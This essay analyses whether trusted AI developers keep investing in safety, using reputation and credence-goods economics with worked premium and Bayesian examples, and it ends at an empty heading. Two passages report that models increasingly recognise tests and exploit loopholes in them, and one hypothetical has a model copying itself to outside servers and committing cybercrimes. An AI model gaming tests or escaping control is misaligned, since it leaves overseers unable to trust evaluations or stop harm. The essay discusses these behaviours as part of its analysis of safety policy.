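# Do established AI firms keep investing in safety once they are trusted, and does compulsory disclosure help?

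## What do reputation, safety investment and disclosure mean for an AI developer?

Companies that sell access to AI models test them before release and know far more about the results than their customers do. Economists have studied this kind of information gap since the early 1970s, in markets including canned fish and car repair. They usually argue that reputation deters sellers of hard-to-judge goods from cheating, because a firm that cheats loses future sales. It is unclear whether reputation still restrains a firm that customers already trust, and whether requiring firms to publish test results would strengthen that restraint.

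Suppose that a developer with a long and good record has a new model ready, and its safety staff ask for four more weeks of testing. The extra testing would require spending on salaries and computing power, and it would delay revenue while rivals keep selling. Customers will see the release date and whatever the developer publishes about its tests, but not the staff's request or the answer. Because they already trust the developer, most will buy on the first day either way. Skipping the extra testing brings a certain and immediate saving, while it hurts the developer only if something goes wrong and somebody connects it with the testing. Some economic models predict that a trusted firm will take the saving, and others predict that it will pay for the tests because it has more to lose than an unknown firm. The claim that trusted firms cut safety is therefore a hypothesis.

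### What customers can find out

*Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a product before purchase, and experience qualities, which show only in use. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. A buyer's main power over a seller of experience qualities is to stop buying, and advertising does little to help before that. Nelson's example is a stomach remedy whose makers call it the most soothing. The claim carries no information, because they would have the same reason to make it if the remedy were the least soothing. A developer's announcement that its new model is its safest so far has the same weakness, unless it comes with something others can check.

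*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn, even after use. Its typical example was repairs. A car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part, which is why people are advised to have the mechanic leave the old part in the trunk. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from this advice. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses the term has since acquired. In the first, buyers feel the benefit but do not know what they needed, as with car repairs. In the second, which is closer to AI safety, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. For example, a shopper who wants tuna from boats that spare dolphins learns nothing about the boats by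 eating it.

A buyer learns how a can of tuna tastes by eating it but never learns its history. AI models also combine attributes that buyers can judge with ones they can't, so it makes more sense to classify each attribute than the whole product. Price and response speed are search qualities. Accuracy on everyday tasks is mostly an experience quality, since a programmer notices code that does not run. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI products, considers the day-to-day reliability of consumer models fairly transparent, because benchmarks for hallucination (the confident statement of false claims) are easy to find and reviewers write up faults in generated code. Trout is less optimistic about business customers, who may deploy a system widely before its consequences become clear, and about slow harms to individual users, such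 as conversations that reinforce a person's delusions.

A tendency to cause rare harm is a credence quality for nearly every individual customer, meaning that they cannot judge it even after using the product. Suppose a carelessly tested model does something seriously harmful once in a million uses, and a carefully tested one does so once in ten million. A customer who uses either model a thousand times has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and so cannot tell them apart. Across a million such customers, the careless model would cause about a thousand harmful events and the careful one about a hundred, a difference that anyone who counted them all could see. The developer is best placed to count because it holds the usage logs, but a bad result would embarrass it.

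A mechanic knows what the car needs, but AI developers often lack the equivalent knowledge about their own products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore escape notice. Part of the benefit of the four extra weeks would be knowledge that the developer lacks and can choose to go without.

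Laboratory evidence on whether reputation disciplines sellers of credence goods is discouraging. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran an experiment in which 936 participants traded under sixteen sets of rules. The rules varied in whether sellers had to supply something good enough for the buyer's need (liability), and whether buyers could check what they had received, recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or choose among sellers. Liability made a large difference to efficiency. Letting buyers recognise sellers made little difference, as the theory had predicted. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not raise efficiency, because sellers often supplied too little.

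For experience goods the picture was better: in an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, sellers who could build a reputation did serve buyers more efficiently. It would be rash to carry the credence result straight over to AI. Each buyer in that experiment knew only his own history with a seller, whereas reviewers and journalists write about AI developers constantly. (Huck and his co-authors did find that a fuller public record added nothing in their setting, so this difference may matter less than it seems to.)

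### Hidden type, hidden effort and reputation

The developer's customers do not know what kind of firm they are dealing with or what it did this time. The first problem leads to adverse selection, in which careless firms can pass for careful ones. The second leads to moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when others cannot see how much care one takes. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing adverse selection as hidden information about a party's type before the two sides deal with each other, and moral hazard as hidden action while they deal. Insurers have long used "moral hazard" more narrowly, for policyholders who grow careless once somebody else bears the loss.

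*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) gives a formal model of AI agents that sell their labour, which applies equally well to a firm. Each agent has a type θ (its ability) and chooses an action *a* (its effort). Both improve the result, but the client observes neither. Not seeing θ creates adverse selection, and not seeing *a* creates moral hazard. The client therefore cannot tell whether a good result came from ability or effort. For example, an able laboratory that skipped the four weeks and a mediocre one that worked through them may release models that look alike.

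The two problems also call for different remedies. A single thorough audit could be enough for years if customers only need to learn what kind of firm they face. Customers who need to know whether the firm took care would get little from last year's audit, because the firm decides how much care to take with each new model.

Reputation is the market's current belief that a firm is competent and careful. Economists usually write it as a probability, from 0 if everybody thinks the firm is careless to 1 if nobody doubts it. Here, an established firm is one already in the market with a high reputation based on a long record. Because reputation is a belief, it can differ from how competent and careful the firm actually is. For example, a developer could halve its testing without any immediate change in what customers think of it.

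In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected developers with better reputations for safety to attract talented staff and customers more easily, and to suffer less if a model played a part in a large incident. They also noticed that these benefits depend on the type of safety work. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to insult a user, which immediately protects the company's reputation. Techniques for supervising much more capable future systems were too early in their development to bring that benefit. A firm concerned with its reputation may well focus on the safety work that people notice.

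Trout points out that customers observe the reputation of a firm, or of a whole industry, more readily than the quality of a single product, and where firms in an industry share one reputation, a careless firm can benefit from the others' caution.

### What counts as safety investment, and who can see it

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to testing, safeguards, monitoring and safety research. Outsiders can see some evidence of each, but seldom the amount.

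| Form of investment | What it involves | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Checking for dangerous capabilities; red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | The results that the developer publishes, but not the tests it skipped |
| Safety training | Collecting or generating data and training the model to avoid toxic replies or refuse misuse | The model's ordinary behaviour, but not the effort behind it |
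| Safeguards | Filters and limits on access | Refusals and restrictions that users run into |
| Monitoring | Looking for misuse and faults after release | Very little until the developer announces an incident |
| Safety research | Studying how models work and how to control them | Published papers |
| Time | Holding a model back | The release date, but not the date on which the model was ready |

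Published research seems the easiest of these to measure, but paper counts can mislead. Delaney and his co-authors found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 per cent concerned better use of human feedback, 24 per cent the inner workings of models, and 11 per cent safety evaluations. But companies keep some safety work private, either because publishing it would help attackers or competitors or because nobody wants to write the paper, so a drop in publications could mean that they are doing less research or keeping more of it private.

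Safety work is also hard to separate from the rest of AI development. Delaney and colleagues observe that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. A developer would keep paying for it even without caring about safety. Anyone who claims that a firm has cut its safety investment therefore has to specify which part, since firms are least likely to cut the parts that also help sell the product.

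Disclosure is the obvious way to inform customers about what they cannot see, and it usually takes the form of a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Under voluntary disclosure the firm chooses which results to include, while under mandatory disclosure it must publish the results it holds and may or may not also have to run the tests. Whether there is a duty to test matters a lot for the developer with four weeks to spend, because a rule that only requires publishing results does not cover tests that nobody ran. A well-known theoretical argument, called unraveling, holds that compulsion is unnecessary because buyers treat silence as bad news, so every firm ends up disclosing. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models grow more capable and are closer to promises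 than to results. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

### Three meanings of "after entry"

Much of the economics concerns what firms do "after entry", and the phrase can refer to three different moments.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), "entry" means that a developer enters the market. The developer then chooses its level of safety investment, once, and bargains over fees with the firms that will use its AI model. It has no track record, so nobody can trust it more or less than before.

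After a model is released, the issue is whether the developer keeps monitoring it while it earns money. A tuna canner can do little about a can that has left the factory, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can still add filters, retrain the model or withdraw it.

Once the market's belief about the firm has settled, customers have seen enough that one more uneventful release hardly changes their opinion. The hypothesis that trusted firms cut safety is mainly about this stage.

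A developer can spend years in the market and still have a contested reputation, while a large company from another industry can bring much of its reputation with it. An established developer also keeps releasing new models. In Nelson's example, a buyer who liked the tuna can expect more of the same tuna next week. An AI developer's customers are in a weaker position, because they extend the trust they formed in the old model to a new one that may differ in ways nobody has yet found.

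### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Reputation works through people who can take their business elsewhere, so its effect depends largely on who is harmed. Trout sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers or third parties, and by whether the harm is small and frequent or rare and very large (above $100 million). A user harmed by following a model's faulty advice is a customer with a small loss. A customer can also suffer a very large loss, as when a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a core technology platform. Third parties include a copyright holder whose work a model reproduces and, in Trout's most serious example, the victims of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anybody shuts it down.

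Reputation and price can in principle deal with harm to customers, and Tsoy shows one route. Several competing firms, travel agencies for instance, pay a developer for the use of its model. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's good name suffers. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit of output as

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^β

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data behind the agency's model, *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β governs how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. More safety data lower *c*, a lower *c* makes access to the model more valuable, and the developer can bargain for a higher fee. It therefore earns something from safety even though Tsoy assumes that accidents do no direct damage to its own reputation.

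However, the developer does not capture the whole gain. Tsoy finds that it may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit, while the competing agencies generally invest more than that. So in this model the developer's incentive can fall short even when paying customers bear every loss. The model covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

The fees that developers and customers negotiate do not reflect losses to third parties. Customers may still care about these losses, out of conscience or because a scandal would affect them too, but they do not bear them. Courts can make the developer pay, but only up to what the firm owns, which may be far less than the damage from a very large accident. Trout argues that competition rewards firms for fixing frequent faults, since a company that solved hallucination would gain a substantial advantage, but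 that it does little to prevent rare catastrophes, because the benefit of care is too uncertain to win sales and young firms have revenue targets to meet. Trout's employer sells insurance and the article recommends compulsory insurance, so the policy conclusion deserves some caution, though the reasoning about customers does not depend on it.

A firm's reputation can still suffer when people other than its customers are harmed or fear harm. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry lost public trust, and its operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. That pressure came only after the accident and fell on careful and careless operators alike. By Trout's account, it worked partly because federal regulators could revoke licences.

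AI developers have sometimes added safeguards before a risk was confirmed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Few paying customers would have noticed if those safeguards had been missing, so the companies had some motive other than the next sale. It could have been public opinion, the prospect of regulation or the convictions of their staff, and we cannot tell which from the decision alone.

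## When does the prospect of future sales keep a firm investing in safety?

Companies may hold a model back because of public opinion or because their staff insist, but economists have mostly asked whether the prospect of future sales is enough on its own. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models the hardest case, in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers care only about wealth. Buyers can't tell whether a product exceeds some minimum quality until after they buy it, but they then share what they find at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, every buyer knows by the next period, and nobody pays it a high price again.

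Even this threat does not work by itself, because competition normally pushes the price down to the cost of production. A firm that sells careful work at cost makes no profit on next year's customers, so it loses nothing when they leave. Skimping this year brings a quick gain, so the firm cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the minimum quality is worth. The careful product then disappears from the market, although some buyers would have paid enough to cover its cost.

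Klein and Leffler's remedy is a quality premium, a margin above the cost of high quality that a firm loses if buyers catch it cutting quality. They compare the premium to protection money and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) works out how large the premium must be, as does an earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980).

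### How large the premium has to be

Suppose a product costs 100 to make carefully and 80 to make carelessly, so cutting quality saves *s* = 20 per unit. The firm sells the same number of units every year at a price of 100 + *m*, where *m* is the premium, and the interest rate *r* is 10 per cent.

A careful firm earns *m* on each unit this year and *m* again in every later year. At interest rate *r*, an endless stream of *m* a year starting next year is worth *m*/*r* today, so care brings in *m* + *m*/*r*. A careless firm earns *m* + *s* this year. If buyers always find out by the end of the year and leave for good, it earns nothing afterwards. Care pays if

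*m* + *m*/*r* ≥ *m* + *s*, which simplifies to *m* ≥ *rs*.

With these numbers the premium must be at least 2, and the price at least 102. Only future premiums deter cheating, because the firm collects this year's premium either way. Klein and Leffler's own model is a little more demanding, since a cheating firm there also expands its output to cheat more people. They still found that a high enough price exists in nearly all realistic cases.

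Now suppose that buyers discover a cut in any given year only with probability *q*. A firm that cuts quality for a year gains *s* for certain and loses a stream worth *m*/*r* with probability *q*. Care pays if *qm*/*r* ≥ *s*, or

*m* ≥ (*r*/*q*) × *s*.

If buyers discover one in twenty cuts to safety, the premium has to be 40. The condition is the same for a firm that plans to cut corners every year until somebody catches it, because it faces the same gamble each year.

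Growth in sales makes the future weigh more. If sales grow at rate *g*, each unit sold today stands for 1 + *g* units next year and (1 + *g*)² the year after, and the future premiums are worth *m*(1 + *g*)/(*r* − *g*), as long as *g* is below *r*. The condition becomes

*m* ≥ *s*(*r* − *g*) / ((1 + *g*)*q*).

If one safety cut in twenty is discovered, 5 per cent growth in demand lowers the premium from 40 to about 19. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that a firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest when it expects demand to grow.

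| Circumstances (*r* = 10%, *s* = 20) | Premium needed | Price, if careful work costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers discover every cut within a year | 2 | 102 |
| Buyers discover every cut, but five years late | about 12 | 112 |
| Buyers discover one cut in twenty; sales grow 5% a year | about 19 | 119 |
| Buyers discover one cut in twenty; sales are constant | 40 | 140 |
| Buyers discover one cut in twenty; each year the firm also has a one-in-five chance of losing its market anyway | 150 | 250 |

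The row for late discovery comes from Shapiro's formula for a delay of *n* years, in which the premium is *s* × ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1). A low chance of discovery matters far more than a delay. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) had already concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag.

For the rare harms that worry people about AI, *q* is small because few customers ever encounter one. If *q* were one in two hundred, the premium would have to be 400 on a product that costs 100. Klein and Leffler saw that buyers might refuse to pay so much. A price that would guarantee quality still exists, but it exceeds what the extra quality is worth to buyers, so they settle for the minimum. *q* is the chance that somebody discovers the cut and customers then leave over it, not the chance of an accident. A leak or an outside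 audit could raise *q* without any accident, and an accident that customers ignore would not raise it (the evidence on whether they do ignore accidents comes later).

Testing is largely a fixed cost. Four weeks of staff time cost about the same whether the model has a thousand users or ten million, so the saving per user from skipping tests shrinks as a developer grows. This makes the condition easier for large firms to meet. But testing can also delay a release, and the revenue postponed grows with sales, so being larger does not reduce that part of the cost per user.

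The profit margin that gives a firm a reason to keep investing in safety is also wider than its accounts suggest. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, point out that the price has to exceed only the costs an established firm can still avoid, which exclude start-up costs. Klein and Leffler likewise treat equipment that a firm cannot resell as a substitute for the price premium, since the firm loses the equipment's value when customers leave. A developer that has already paid to train a model could therefore report an overall loss and still have a great deal to lose from a scandal. But if it must train a new model every year to keep its customers, training becomes an avoidable cost again and the margin shrinks.

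### What raises the effective interest rate

Anything that makes next year's sales count for less affects the firm in the same way as a higher interest rate. Shapiro's examples include infrequent sales, long delays before buyers learn the truth, and buyers who are slow to revise their opinions.

Fear of losing the market can also weaken a firm's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that a rival takes the firm's customers, however careful the firm has been. Its expected sales then shrink at rate *h*, and the condition for growing sales applies with *g* = −*h*. With *h* at 20 per cent, the premium rises from 40 to 150, as in the last row of the table. This can happen even if the firm's managers are as patient about money as anybody else, because they doubt that they will still have the customers whose trust they would be protecting.

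Belief in a decisive prize has a similar effect. Imagine a developer that expects one company to build, within a few years, a system so capable that its owner need no longer compete for customers. When the contest ends, the premium ends for everybody: the winner stops depending on customers' good opinion, and the losers have no customers left. The yearly chance that the contest ends therefore enters the condition exactly as *h* does. The belief also makes delay dearer. If the prize is worth a billion dollars and four weeks of testing lower the chance of winning by one percentage point, skipping the tests saves an additional ten million. (A developer that thought the prize would go to the most trusted company would reason the other way.)

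Klein and Leffler show that if everybody knows when a firm's last period will be, no price premium is high enough to stop it from cheating. In the final year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this pay only for minimum quality. The year before then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. If buyers know that the firm will not last for ever but not when it will end, the premium can still deter cheating.

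The theory does allow a trusted firm to cut safety when buyers cannot see what its managers expect. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price*, describe a 1994 model by Gale and Rosenthal in which established firms randomly receive "death notices", private warnings that they will close after some number of periods. A firm with little time left is tempted to cheat, and its customers keep paying the old price because they don't know about the notice. An AI company whose leaders privately concluded that the race would be over in two years would be in much the same position.

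### How a premium survives free entry

A margin of 40 on a product that costs 100 should attract new firms, but Klein and Leffler argue that newcomers cannot win customers by undercutting, because buyers know that a firm charging less than the quality-assuring price would profit more by cheating on quality. Firms instead compete by spending on things that are worth something only under their own name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, until the spending has absorbed the profit. In the simplest case above, where a premium of 2 a year is worth 20 today, a firm would spend about 20 in this way for each unit of annual sales. It forfeits that money if its customers leave, so Klein and Leffler call it a hostage.

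This gives advertising a use that Nelson's stomach remedy seemed to rule out. When a firm visibly spends money that it could recover only over years of sales, buyers can infer that it expects to stay in business that long.

In Shapiro's model, a new firm builds its reputation by selling at a loss. Buyers have no reason to believe that it is careful, so it must begin by selling at 80, the price of a minimum-quality product, while spending 100 on each unit. It loses 20 in the first year and earns 2 in every later year, a return of exactly 10 per cent. If this premium of 2 were lower, established firms would cheat, and if it were higher, more firms would enter. A careful firm therefore makes no unusual profit over its lifetime, though it looks very profitable if its reputation is not counted as an asset.

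In Shapiro's model, a careful newcomer sells at a loss until buyers notice its quality, which takes longer when care is hard to see. If buyers have only a one-in-twenty chance of noticing each year, the losses last twenty years on average, and few investors would wait that long. The premium is also only just large enough to keep an established firm honest, so a firm that becomes slightly less patient, or slightly harder to catch, does better by cutting quality.

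Rasmusen and Perri doubted part of Klein and Leffler's account. If all firms have the same costs and buyers know those costs, a firm gains nothing from conspicuous spending on signs. The firms that buyers happen to trust keep their profit even with free entry, because newcomers cannot attract customers at any price. Conspicuous spending makes sense only when firms differ in ways buyers cannot see. In Rasmusen and Perri's own model, careful work costs some firms more than others. A high-cost firm might enter, charge 102, sell careless work that costs it 80, keep the difference of 22 and leave the market. If buyers trust only firms that have visibly spent 22 at the start, this plan is no longer profitable, while a low-cost firm just recovers the outlay from its premium of 2 a year. If careless work costs the high-cost firms 85, an outlay of 17 is enough and the low-cost firms keep some profit.

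The signal fails if weaker firms can make low-quality goods more cheaply than better firms can. This could happen in AI, where a company can sell access to an openly published model without having paid to train it.

Rasmusen's earlier model, in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), treats the profit more simply. Entering the market has a fixed cost, and firms keep entering until each sells so little that its margin barely covers that cost. This may be the best description of frontier AI, where a newcomer has to pay for a very large training run before it sells anything.

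### Stiglitz's objection

Stiglitz (1989), in *Imperfect information in the product market*, raised what became the standard objection to the idea that a price premium keeps firms careful, which is that competition should destroy the premium. Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, explain how. A newcomer can briefly offer a low price, perhaps with slightly lower quality, and announce that it will charge the full premium later. A firm collects this year's price whether or not it cheats, so one that charges 125 this year and 140 from next year has as much to lose by cheating as one that charges 140 throughout. Buyers who work this out should trust the newcomer and switch. But every other firm can do the same every year, and then the future premium that gives them all a reason to take care never arrives.

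One reply is that buyers will not believe a firm that cuts its price. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found outcomes in which no firm cuts its price, because buyers know that a lower price would make low quality more profitable. Fedele and Tedeschi reach a similar result in a market where cheating only sometimes becomes known, and firms in their model earn a lasting profit on each sale. But their condition for honest behaviour assumes that a firm offers the same terms in every period, so it deals well with a permanent price cut and less well with the temporary one that troubled Stiglitz. To deter a temporary cut, buyers must treat any discount as a bad sign. Customers of AI companies are unlikely to do that, since cheaper computing gives a developer an innocent reason to charge less.

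Fedele and Tedeschi also assume that word of cheating spreads faster about large firms, citing as indirect evidence that more analysts follow such firms. Under this assumption, a large firm can credibly promise higher quality than a small one, and each new entrant lowers quality by reducing every firm's market share. If word spreads faster about small firms, the result reverses and more entry raises quality. The model does not show which assumption holds for AI developers, although the press watches the largest ones most closely.

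Fedele and Tedeschi mention other replies that add something to the market. In some models, customers find it expensive to change suppliers. In another, a few firms collude, so that rivals punish a firm for cutting its price and customers punish it for cutting quality. Stiglitz also asked why a customer would abandon a trusted firm after one bad experience that might have been bad luck. Hörner answers in *Reputation and Competition* (2002) that rivals with clean records are available, so the customer loses nothing by leaving. Rasmusen and Perri give the simplest reply. Buyers expect care only from certain firms at a certain price, so no firm can attract customers by cutting its price. I think this is consistent but not convincing, because they say their model doesn't explain where the expectation comes from.

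### Minimum quality standards

A government can also reduce the temptation to cut corners directly, by banning the worst products. In Shapiro's formula, the premium is proportional to *s*, the difference in cost between careful work and the lowest quality a firm can sell. If a rule makes even careless firms spend 90, *s* falls from 20 to 10, and the premium falls from 40 to 20 when one cut in twenty is detected. Buyers who want high quality then pay less. Buyers who would have been content with something basic pay more or go without, and Shapiro found that even the best standard excludes some products that some people would have chosen. He also noted that a higher standard reduces the value of a good reputation, because a newcomer loses less while building one. Established firms may therefore have a financial reason to resist standards they already meet.

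No firm cheats in Shapiro's model, but trusted firms sometimes do in Panzar and Savage's. In theirs, each firm pays part of its costs in advance and then learns whether the rest will be high or low that year. If those remaining costs are very high, a trusted firm delivers low quality at the high price and gives up its reputation. Buyers know what share of trusted firms will cheat them but not which ones.

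Panzar and Savage find that a trusted firm gives up on quality at the same cost level at which a newcomer gives up trying to build a reputation. So trust doesn't change how much a firm is willing to pay for quality. Once costs reach that level, the newcomer shuts down for the year because it can charge only the low price, while the trusted firm can collect the high price for poor work.

In Panzar and Savage's numerical example, which has very large swings in cost, 44 per cent of trusted firms cheat when there is no standard. Buyers pay $4.33 for a trusted firm's product and receive an average quality of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A minimum standard of 0.5 leaves the number of cheats unchanged but limits how far they can lower quality, so average quality rises to 0.78 and the price to $4.42. The price peaks at $4.45 with a standard of 0.7 and falls to $4.03 with a standard of 1. When cost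 swings are small enough that no firm cheats, a standard lowers the price, as Shapiro predicted. Panzar and Savage conclude that a standard can raise the price of good products and that buyers could in some cases do better without one, but they don't say how often this happens.

They also leave out harm to bystanders, which they list as a separate reason for having standards. That omission is large for AI, because a premium mainly protects the people who pay it, while a standard applies no matter who would be hurt. But a regulator can enforce only what it can verify. It could check that a developer spent four weeks on testing, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the testers searched thoroughly, especially when, as Bengio and colleagues reported, models increasingly recognise tests.

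### When nobody expects care

Care can be profitable when the premium condition holds, but firms may still not take care, even where customers would willingly pay the premium. Rasmusen and Perri describe a "Pessimistic Equilibrium" in which buyers expect every firm to sell low quality and buy from none of them. A new firm that promised careful work at the right price would find no customers, so it would have no future sales to protect and would cheat if anyone did buy. The buyers' suspicion is therefore correct, although the same firm would have been careful if they had trusted it.

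Buyers can also trust the wrong firms. In Rasmusen and Perri's model, sales depend on which firms buyers expect to be careful, so the only firms that sell anything can be those for which care is expensive. They charge more than firms with lower costs of care would need to, but those firms stay out of the market because buyers would not believe they were careful. Buyers might instead believe that firms that were careful in the past will be careful in the future, as long as the premium stays high. Rasmusen and Perri credit a referee with the observation that firms would then race to enter early and win buyers' trust, spending the profits they expected from that trust on the race, much as firms do in a patent race.

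## Does a firm invest less once its reputation is secure?

Firms that win the race for buyers' trust end up with reputations that bad news may hardly dent. Suppose that in any year a careful developer has a serious public incident with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.5. Customers think a certain developer as likely to be careful as careless, so its reputation is 0.50. After an incident, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives) puts its reputation at

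0.50 × 0.1 / (0.50 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

Now take a developer whose customers start out 99 per cent sure that it is careful. The same incident leaves its reputation at

0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

These customers are reasoning correctly. Even careful developers have an incident one year in ten, so customers who were nearly certain the developer was careful put this one down to bad luck. They would need to see three incidents in three years before they thought the developer was more likely careless than careful.

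The reward for care shrinks in the same way. A year without an incident raises a reputation of 0.50 to 0.64, but raises one of 0.99 only to about 0.994. Since care lowers the chance of an incident by 0.4, it raises expected reputation over the year by about 0.19 for a developer starting at 0.50 and by about 0.017 for one starting at 0.99. If customers pay in proportion to their trust, the more trusted developer earns about an eleventh as much per customer from the same effort. It could make up the difference with eleven times as many customers, which is plausible for a market leader. A developer that almost nobody trusts, with a reputation of 0.01, gains least (about 0.006), because customers attribute its year without an incident to luck.

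### Effort while ability is in doubt

The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers would often work hard without bonus contracts, because they care about their reputations in the labour market. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, built a model to find out when this is true. A manager's output in a year is

*y* = *η* + *a* + *ε*,

where *η* is talent, *a* is effort and *ε* is luck. Nobody knows *η*, including the manager. Employers see output but not effort, and they pay each year's wage in advance, equal to the output they expect. Effort this year therefore earns nothing this year. It raises output, which employers partly read as talent, and so raises later wages.

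Employers know this and allow for the effort they expect, so the manager's work doesn't mislead them about his talent. He still has to work, because if he did less than they expected, they would mistake the weaker results for a lack of talent. Holmstrom compares the situation to a rat race.

The manager works harder when employers have more to learn about the manager's talent. Suppose that employers' initial information is about as reliable as one year's output, and that money next year is worth 0.9 of money now. An extra unit of output in the first year then adds about 1.56 to the present value of later wages. In the tenth year it adds about 0.53, and in the thirtieth less than 0.25, because each new result is a smaller part of a longer record. Effort is efficient when one more unit of output costs the manager exactly 1, so the manager works too hard early on and too little later, with effort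 falling towards zero as employers come to know the manager's talent.

In this model, a manager's effort fades because employers become certain of the manager's ability. It fades just as much for a manager known to be mediocre as for one known to be brilliant. For a trusted AI developer, the model implies that the length of its record weakens the incentive to invest in safety, and a long bad record would do the same.

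The fading stops if talent keeps changing. Holmstrom lets it drift a little at random each year, so that old results go out of date and employers never finish learning. Effort then settles at a steady level. If talent varies from year to year as much as luck does, an extra unit of output is worth about 0.85 in later wages for ever. If the variance of the yearly change is only a hundredth of the variance of luck, the figure is still about 0.46. Steady effort never exceeds the efficient level, and it comes closer when the manager is more patient, when talent changes more and when output reveals talent more accurately. (Accuracy does not help without limit in every model, and Moav and Neeman found a point beyond which more precise information weakens effort.)

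An AI developer that trains a new model every year, with new methods and partly new staff, resembles a manager whose talent keeps changing, but only if customers see it that way. If they carry their trust over from the old model, new results change their opinion less and less, as they would for a manager whose talent is fixed. The incentive to invest in safety is even weaker when harms are rare, because the care that prevents them barely shows in a single year's results.

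Holmstrom also gives an example that points the other way. If output is talent multiplied by effort, managers work more than is efficient if employers think they are talented, and less than is efficient if employers think they are untalented. Safety testing could be like this if an able team finds far more faults per week than a weak one. A highly regarded developer would then test the most. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmstrom's paper and found that its results remained qualitatively the same.

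### Competent and inept firms

In that model, a manager's talent is useful to employers even when the manager does no work. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) studies a market where a firm's ability is worth nothing to customers unless the firm makes an effort. Inept firms can only make a low effort. Competent firms can choose high effort but are tempted to save the cost. Customers see noisy signs of effort, and competent firms work to distinguish themselves from inept ones.

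If a firm's type never changes, the incentive to work for a good reputation collapses, even for young firms. Wolitzky (2024) explains why in *Lecture 10*, a set of slides from a game theory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a long run of good results, a competent firm's reputation is "entrenched", and the firm can safely stop working. Customers foresee this, so they will not pay a high price to a firm at the top. A firm just below the top then has no reason to improve its reputation, so it stops working as well. The same reasoning applies to each lower level in turn. In Holmstrom's model, young managers work for a good reputation because it keeps its value after effort stops, since talent still produces something.

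A trusted firm can keep making an effort if firms sometimes change type without customers noticing. Take the incident probabilities from the opening example, and suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the firm's type is redrawn, with competent and inept equally likely. Customers who expect competent firms to make an effort then never become more than about 89 per cent sure that this firm is competent, however long it goes without an incident. Because of this remaining doubt, an incident at that point lowers its reputation to about 0.62. That loss of roughly 0.28, compared with 0.04 for a firm at 0.99 whose type is fixed, gives the firm a reason to keep making an effort.

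Wolitzky adds two qualifications. If a firm's type changes in every period, its past results don't help customers predict its future ones, and no firm makes an effort. Even if types change only occasionally, there is another equilibrium in which customers expect no effort and firms make none, much like Rasmusen and Perri's pessimistic equilibrium.

Mailath and Samuelson also studied who takes over an established name when a firm leaves the market. Competent newcomers mostly want an average reputation, which they can build into a good one. Inept newcomers prefer a low reputation, or else buy a high one and deplete it. The opening example shows why a high reputation attracts them. An inept owner has an incident every two years on average, but if customers do not notice the change of owner, a reputation of 0.99 would take nine years or more, on average, to fall below one half.

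An AI company could go through the same change without a sale if the people who insisted on testing left and the company kept its name. This inference from the theory suggests that customers should pay more attention to departures of safety staff than to another year without incidents, because after those departures the old record may no longer describe the company.

### Why a reputation for care wears out

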